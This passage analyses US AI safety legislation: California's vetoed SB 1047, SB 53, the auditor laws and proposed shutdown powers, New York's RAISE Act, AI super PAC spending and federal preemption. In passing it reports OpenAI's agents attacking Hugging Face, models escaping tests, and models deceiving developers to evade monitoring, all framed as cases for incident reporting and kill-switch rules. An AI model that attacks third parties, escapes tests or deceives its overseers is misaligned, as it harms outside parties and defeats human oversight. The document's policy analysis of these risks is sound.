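The final text of the vetoed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. State officials could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but they could have adjusted the cost threshold only for inflation. The bill would therefore have covered fewer models of a given size as computing got cheaper. For example, if 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price of computing then halved, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model before the bill covered it.

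Before training began, the developer had to be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer wrote its own conditions for a shutdown. A state official couldn't shut the model down directly, though the attorney general could ask a court for an order.

The bill also required the developer to write a safety protocol, follow it and publish a redacted version. Companies already did something similar voluntarily, but the bill added a duty to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, the developer could not release it, or use it internally for anything except training and testing.

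From 2026, the vetoed bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year and show the attorney general the full report on request. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill would also have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers from retaliation for warning the state about a dangerous model, whether or not the company had broken the law.

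The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $200 million, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for later ones. The attorney general could seek these penalties only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but could also sue for damages, which had no fixed limit. A court could judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care by comparing its precautions with those of similar companies. That comparison would have helped the case against a company that was less careful than its rivals, but would have helped less if all of them were careless.

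### Support, opposition and amendments

Bengio, Russell, Hinton and Musk supported the bill. Bengio and Russell had asked the US Senate in 2023 to require AI licences. Wiener argued that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI's Kwon wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation. Academics and developers who shared their models freely worried that they would be responsible for what other people did with modified copies. The final text partly addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety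 bill* (2024) reports that some prominent Democrats, including former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, also criticized the bill.

The legislature amended the bill at least six times between May and late August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). The most important changes came in August, after Anthropic had asked for several of them. Wiener gave up a new state division that would have supervised developers, criminal penalties for lying to it, and most fines for violations that hadn't yet hurt anyone. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models remained, but its main job was to approve regulations on matters such as the compute threshold. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI still opposed it.

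The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May, as California Compute's *SB 1047 veto* notes. The final votes, listed in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, so opposition had grown despite the concessions. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the Assembly's 80 members, or 54. Wiener would have been six votes short even if every supporter had been willing to defy the governor.

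### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it didn't take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

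Compute is a poor measure of danger, but SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also has a threshold of 10^26 operations, so this objection can't have been insurmountable. His point about high-risk settings makes sense for a system that screens job applicants, but less sense for a general-purpose model that can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That understates the bill's requirements, since a developer with a weak policy could still have broken the duty of reasonable care or the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Accountable Tech, a campaign group, called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

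### The governor's expert group

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced a group of experts to advise the state on frontier models. They included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. In his *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom describes their June 2025 report as an empirical analysis of what frontier models can do and the risks that follow, with recommendations on balancing transparency, safety and trust with innovation. The group also concluded that the industry needed independent outside evaluations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

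This was effectively a briefing that the governor had requested. ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers, whereas the California group was advising the person who had vetoed the bill and had already said publicly that he wanted some kind of law. He had also chosen the advisers, so he could have picked people who would tell him what he wanted to hear. Li had argued against SB 1047 that summer because she thought it would harm academic research and openly shared models. Her opposition makes her group's recommendation of outside evaluation more persuasive, because SB 1047 had contained a version of it.

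Newsom said in a 2026 order that SB 53 "built on" the group's recommendations. Nobody can know whether he would have signed a similar bill without them. The report may have changed his mind or given him a respectable reason to sign something after a controversial veto. Either way, the legislature acted on its transparency advice first and left mandatory outside checks for later.

### What SB 53 kept

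According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 53 requires certain developers to publish safety frameworks, report specified critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. These developers must also file transparency reports and risk assessments. The table compares SB 53's main provisions with those of SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
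|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | 10^26 operations |
| Safety rules | Write, publish and follow a protocol, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | Depends on the developer's framework |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | Not required |
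| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees, but not contractors or former employees |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage |

Wiener had kept the disclosure duties and dropped most of the safety duties. The resulting law was close to what leading developers had promised in Seoul, except that breaking the promise was now illegal. This change matters most for a company that would otherwise publish nothing, and much less for one that already publishes a framework written to suit itself.

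### One developer under both bills

In a hypothetical case, a developer has spent $200 million and 3 × 10^26 operations on a new model. Two weeks before release, its testers find that the model can plan and carry out an attack on a power grid with little help.

Under SB 1047, the company would have to add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. If it was, the company could not sell the model or use it internally. If the company went ahead, a senior officer would have to sign a statement to the attorney general within 30 days, describing the harm the model could do and how the company had checked its safeguards. The auditor would later examine the decision. The company would make the first judgement and might get it wrong, but the attorney general could ask a court to stop the release without waiting for an attack.

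Under SB 53, the outcome depends on the framework the company has already published. If the framework rules out releasing a model with this ability, the company has to comply or change the framework. If it calls only for closer monitoring, the company can monitor the model and release it on schedule. The law protects an employee who thinks this is reckless and reports it to the state, but it doesn't protect a contractor who ran the tests.

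Discovering the ability in a test would probably not be a reportable incident under SB 1047, because nothing has yet gone wrong. It would be different if the model broke out of the test. If OpenAI had treated the alert of 27 June 2026 as a reportable incident, SB 1047's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, eight days before the main part of the attack on Hugging Face began. SB 53's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when the attack was at its peak. But staff who let the test continue might well not have reported the alert under either rule.

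### What the law has produced

SB 53 took effect in 2026. After that summer's incidents, Newsom asked officials in September how to update the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. His request suggests that the law did not clearly cover them. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also requires a possible loss far greater than anything known to have happened at Hugging Face.

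On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. He called it the predictable result of putting growth ahead of safety and one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both kinds of claim existed long before SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

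In the suit, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had been open about the incidents, was cooperating with his office and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI company had found. No court has yet ruled on these claims, but if Bonta is right, the state's attorney general still had no complete list of the incidents months after SB 53 took effect.

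SB 53 has at least not driven away investors. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Investors might have reacted differently to SB 1047, which would have been much more expensive to comply with. The money also helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, which gives California's politicians a reason to go easy on the companies they supervise, although Bonta still decided to sue OpenAI.

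### The laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on who may check AI companies. Neither law requires a company to be checked, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't take a job in which they have a financial interest, review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years, and each report must describe the audit's limits. An auditor hired only to satisfy the White House accord would apparently not need to register, because the accord isn't state law.

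SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, adds an optional higher tier. Auditors who show the state that they can assess AI risks may become "independent verification organizations", which must report each year on their methods and on funding that might affect their independence. In a lawsuit over harm from a developer's model, the developer's having had such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Lawyers aren't sure how courts will interpret this phrase, but it gives companies some reason to pay for an audit. Newsom's September order brought forward the start of both schemes. The criteria for the higher tier are now due by May 2027 and the register by December 2027.

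SB 813 resembles the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed, except that a company in California can decide not to buy any supervision.

OpenAI supported both laws while asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would create its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing. Anthropic later welcomed the attention to independent evaluation in the governor's November proposals.

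The companies' attitude may be a sign that the rules are workable. OpenAI had fought SB 1047, which required audits, and by September 2026 it had seen the damage poor controls could cause. A developer that intends to use outside evaluators anyway benefits from a common standard, because approval from a respected auditor is worth more than approval from an unknown one. The trade association's opposition suggests that some software companies expected the laws to impose real costs.

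The less flattering explanation is that OpenAI was supporting laws that required almost nothing of it. It can decline an audit, or choose its own auditor and cite the result in court if sued. By November at least eight other states were suing it over harm from ChatGPT, so being able to cite an audit could be valuable. OpenAI may also have called for national rules because it wanted Congress to replace stricter state laws, though it did ask for mandatory rules.

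This second explanation fits the text of the laws better, since a voluntary audit is easy to support. The companies' response to compulsory audits will be a better test. Rif Saurous of METR, the group that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Registration can keep out an auditor with an obvious conflict of interest, but auditors will still feel pressure to please the companies that could hire them again.

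### The return of the off switch

Newsom's September order also led to a new group of four advisers, including Hadfield and the Stanford professor Rob Reich. He asked them whether particular changes to the law would be feasible and effective, a much narrower question than his earlier one about what evidence-based regulation might look like. He gave officials until 16 November to send him recommendations. One of the proposed changes was a "kill switch" for frontier models, an idea that CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* traces to the bill he had vetoed.

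The recommendations restore much of SB 1047 and go further in places. The state would set minimum safety standards, and licensed auditors would test models throughout training, development and deployment. Officials might assign the auditors, which would address the pressure Saurous described. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, a day sooner than under SB 1047, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

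The biggest change is who could shut a model down. Under SB 1047, it would have been the developer. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the new proposal would let state officials order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed. Requiring compelling evidence protects companies from overcautious officials, but that evidence may be hard to gather in time. For example, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face a week after the attack ended.

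None of this is law, and the legislature doesn't return until 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

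## New York's RAISE Act, election spending and the fight over state laws

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, a few months before Newsom signed SB 53 in California. Two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, sponsored it. Their text was closer than SB 53 to the bill Newsom had vetoed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December only after the legislature agreed to weaken it. In 2026 an industry-backed fund spent more than $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress. Meanwhile, the White House and some members of Congress were trying to override state AI laws.

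### What Hochul changed

A governor of New York can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. Hochul signed the RAISE Act this way on 19 December, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The legislature then repealed the original text and replaced it, and Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026.

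The table compares the version that legislators passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with its replacement, the Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Hochul signed the first version in December, with the promise that it would be changed.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing, plus some cheaper models trained on their output | Over 10^26 operations |
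| Developers with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on training such models | Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | Depends on the developer's framework |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
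| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Andrews writes that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. According to the New York Law Journal (2025), Hochul negotiated the timing and pushed the penalties down. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that most of her changes brought the law into line with California's.

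The biggest loss was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The ban would have applied even if the developer's safety rules allowed the release. Under the amended law, as under SB 53, the decision to release a model depends on the developer's own framework.

The revenue test also exempts some companies from parts of the law. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion from investors, spends $300 million training a frontier model and has hardly any customers yet. It would have had all the duties of a large developer under the June version, but the amended version does not require it to have a safety framework. It must still publish a short report on matters such as the model's languages and intended uses, and report critical incidents, but the fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

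The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline but narrowed what a developer has to report. Under the June version, a developer had to report a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the episode was clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Under the amended version, a developer has to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody or causes catastrophic damage. The developer also has to report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

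OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face. Under the June version of the RAISE Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack. That version would already have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul's signature. Under the amended version, OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report unless its agents had deceived the company itself.

The cut in penalties matters less than it appears to, because the old maximum was already low. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from 0.05% of annual revenue to 0.005%, while the EU can fine such a company up to 3%. The June version also let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to change its behaviour, but the amended section on violations provides only for fines.

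New York did gain a permanent office with power to write detailed rules, which California's law lacks. Large developers will fund it. They must normally send it summaries every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and they must register with it every two years. A large developer that hasn't registered may not operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles a licence, but a company registers by supplying details of its owners and contacts, and doesn't have to show that its models are safe. The office is part of a department that mainly supervises banks and insurers, so it will need to hire people who understand AI.

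### How super PACs work

Federal law limits a donor to giving each candidate a few thousand dollars per election. A super PAC can accept unlimited money from people and companies and spend it on ads for or against a candidate, as long as it doesn't give the candidate money or coordinate with the campaign. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Some super PACs have a sister non-profit that can run "issue ads", which promote a political position without telling viewers how to vote. These non-profits generally don't have to name their donors, so the FEC's records understate what an industry spends on politics.

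Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 and favours light federal rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested in OpenAI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on other outlets, describes a main fund, one affiliate for Democrats, another for Republicans and a non-profit for issue ads. According to the article, the main fund reported raising $50.3 million in its FEC filing.

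The model for this spending was Fairshake, a super PAC backed by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 it spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost his seat. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who want tighter rules, and giving money to friendly candidates in both parties. One well-publicised defeat can make other legislators cautious, and it costs far less than campaigning against all of them.

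Two former members of Congress set up the non-profit Public First Action in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Public First Action is linked to two super PACs, one for each party. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists more openness from AI companies among the group's priorities, along with opposition to overriding state laws without a strong federal standard.

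Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says the group may not use either donation to influence an election. This condition keeps the company's money out of campaign advertising, but it can also free other donors' money for that purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million of his own, which he could allow it to spend on candidates. So each network had money from people who run a frontier developer, and the contest was partly between OpenAI's backers and Anthropic's.

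### The campaign against Bores

Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, which is so safely Democratic that the party's primary on 23 June effectively decided the seat. He centred his campaign on AI safety and wanted independent testing of frontier models and possibly a kill switch. Bores is the only candidate Leading the Future has opposed. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir and taken donations from Palantir employees, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. A group can hurt a candidate this way without arguing against AI regulation, which many voters support.

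With most votes counted, Micah Lasher, another state legislator, led Bores 39% to 35%. Sledge calculated from FEC records that the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the year's primaries. Transformer's total is over $27 million because it also counts other AI funds. Leading the Future spent just over $8 million of that total, and groups supporting Bores spent well over twice as much.

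The side with more AI money lost, so the result is poor evidence that such money decides elections. But Lasher also had at least $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Together with Leading the Future's $8 million, that makes about $18 million, close to the roughly $19 million that AI safety funds spent on Bores. Lasher was the favourite from the start, with endorsements from Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Some people also think the attacks helped Bores by making him better known. Nobody can tell from one race which of these factors mattered.

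Lasher promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either AI company when protecting children, jobs and the environment. Bores's defeat did not affect the RAISE Act, which was already law.

The attack on Bores also helped Leading the Future's opponents raise money. A week after the primary, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested, though he had given the group $25 million earlier in the year.

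### The midterm elections

Both networks then mostly stayed out of close general elections. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested ones. The table lists some of the races where they spent money in 2026.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| House primary, North Carolina | Over $1.6 million from Public First for Valerie Foushee | She won narrowly |
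| House primary, New York | Over $8 million from Leading the Future against Bores, $15 million from Public First for him | Bores lost |
| Governor, Florida | Over $2 million from Leading the Future for Byron Donalds | He won |
| Senate, South Carolina | Over $4 million from Leading the Future's side for Darline Graham | She lost |

AI super PACs made their biggest general election bet in South Carolina and lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the spending there at $4.8 million, through a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future. Graham was a Republican senator in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

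By the end of the election, Public First had spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Fairshake spent $166 million and Elon Musk more than $445 million, so AI spending was large for a single issue but not for the election as a whole.

Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress (59%) won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two bills, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future won with 41 of its 48 candidates (85%), with two races still to be called.

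These rates are very weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. If each of the 48 had started with a 90% chance of winning, about 43 would have won without any help. Public First may have done worse only because it chose harder races. Measuring the money's effect would take a randomised experiment like the ones on briefings.

The election also took place during a national swing to the Democrats, who won both chambers. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But the second finding combines AI with data centres, and a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have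 no opinion on whether anyone should audit OpenAI.

Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee their support either. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation after Leading the Future paid for his advertisements. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries in the House, called for federal guardrails.

The results can't show how many legislators avoided the subject after watching what happened to Bores, because a bill that nobody sponsors leaves no record. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive group, thinks members will fear voters much more than the industry's money. He may be right while public anger lasts, but the industry will still have its money when voters' attention shifts.

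Leading the Future also needs fewer allies than its opponents, because it mostly wants to stop or soften bills. Democrats will have 56 senators in the new Congress, so they need at least four Republicans to end debate on a bill. To override a Trump veto, they would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House. A donor who can get a meeting with a few wavering members might be able to block a law that most of Congress supports.

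Companies must disclose what they pay lobbyists to contact legislators and officials separately from election spending. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and Anthropic $720,000, far less than the two networks spent on a single House primary in 2026.

### Attempts to override state laws

The outcome of a fight like New York's would matter much less under federal preemption, because Congress could override a state law that the industry had failed to stop. The table lists the main attempts at federal preemption in order.

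| Attempt | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in a budget bill, 2025 | Suspend state AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365, 11 December 2025 | Set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws, and deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | In force, but without a court ruling against a state law |
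| White House framework, 20 March 2026 | Ask Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | A proposal with no legal force |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, 1 July 2026 | Declare that federal rules already override some conflicting state laws | Still a proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July 2026 | Stop states from adding certain duties for developers | Not passed, and one of its two authors is rewriting it |

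Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the executive branch's measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the authority to cancel state laws.

Federal pressure may have had some effect even without a court victory. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one that mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, because Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025.

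The White House also intervened against a Utah bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't turn most of his party's primary voters against him.

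### The House bill

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had led the 2024 task force on AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Later that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against a three-year freeze in a House draft called the Great American AI Act, evidently the same draft.

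The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is narrower. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas at the core of the RAISE Act and SB 53: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI.

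On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. For example, if Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but the federal deadline would override another state's 30-day deadline. If the federal rule were a ceiling, it would replace New York's deadline too.

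A federal floor is harder to apply when state and federal laws differ in several ways. If a state gave developers 15 days to report incidents but included near misses, and Congress gave them 72 hours but required reports only of injuries, a court would have to decide which law protected the public better.

Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill will expire when this Congress ends in January unless it passes first.

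### One national rule or fifty

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, makes much of the industry's case for preemption. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers all state AI laws, so it is little help in judging the cost of the few that apply to frontier developers.

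Conflicting duties are a better argument. At a debate on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of laws that require a service to check users' ages but restrict the personal information it can collect to do so. He added that small businesses find it hardest to keep up with different rules and may leave some states (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

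This argument is weaker against frontier laws. New York and California use the same thresholds for computing and revenue, and a developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident also meets California's 15-day deadline. Small businesses are mostly exempt. The RAISE Act also lets New York's new office accept incident reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule, so a company could avoid reporting under two systems if Congress created such a rule.

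Supporters of preemption also point out that AI is an interstate business. People in every state can use a model trained in California, so a developer may apply the strictest state's rules everywhere, and voters in the other 49 states have no say in those rules. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce to deal with problems like this. But a state law isn't invalid just because it affects businesses elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states.

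The main argument against overriding state laws now is that Congress has nothing to replace them with. The moratorium of 2025 would have suspended state laws for ten years without creating federal safety duties for frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act is easier to defend because it includes federal duties, but if these proved too weak, states couldn't correct them. In the December debate, Fiefia objected to a three-year preemption provision, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

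He accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, also sees value in a consistent national law if Congress matches the strongest state protections. So the two sides disagree less about whether a national law would be useful than about what states should be allowed to do before one passes and whether they may exceed its requirements afterwards.

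### States kept legislating

States kept pursuing AI laws despite the threat of preemption. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA asked him to veto it. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, which neither New York nor California requires. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding an audit requirement like this, whereas Trahan's version would allow it if it protected the public better than the federal rule. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, and legislators there are considering mandatory audits.

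The midterms also gave Democrats six more governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more states. Lau and colleagues think states may now move faster than Congress. But having a Democratic governor doesn't guarantee a strict law, since Hochul and Newsom both insisted on weaker ones.

Nobody on the December panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York's new office will probably have been receiving incident reports for some time before any federal law could replace the act.

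## Congress after the AI incidents of 2026

While the states were passing these laws, members of Congress were hearing more about the dangers of AI. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Within two days, House members had introduced two bills that would let the federal government halt a model, and by September dozens of members wanted urgent action. Congress had still passed no safety law for frontier developers by early December.

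### Briefings before the attack

In June 2025 the House committee on competition with China questioned Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had proposed regulatory markets with Hadfield. The other witnesses were Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for an AI advocacy group, and Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst. The hearing was mainly about staying ahead of China, but Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether one country losing control of its AI could become a problem for the whole world. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on a bill to make AGI safe. The bill he and the Republican chair introduced that day was instead meant to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, which both parties could support without taking a position on loss of control.

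Hawley and Blumenthal did not turn their 2023 framework into a bill in that Congress, but they introduced a bill in September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which did not pass, would have covered systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would have set up a federal testing programme, partly to give Congress the "empirical data" it needed to regulate later.

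In April 2026, House Oversight held a roundtable on AI, legislators saw a demonstration of models without safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic held private sessions for them. The companies know their models better than anyone else, but they have a stake in what Congress decides. As with Schumer's forums in 2023, outsiders can't check what legislators asked in private or how the companies answered.

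### Two bills in one day

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. The text of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, which suggests that it was not drafted in response to the attack, although Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) covers the bills and the attack together.

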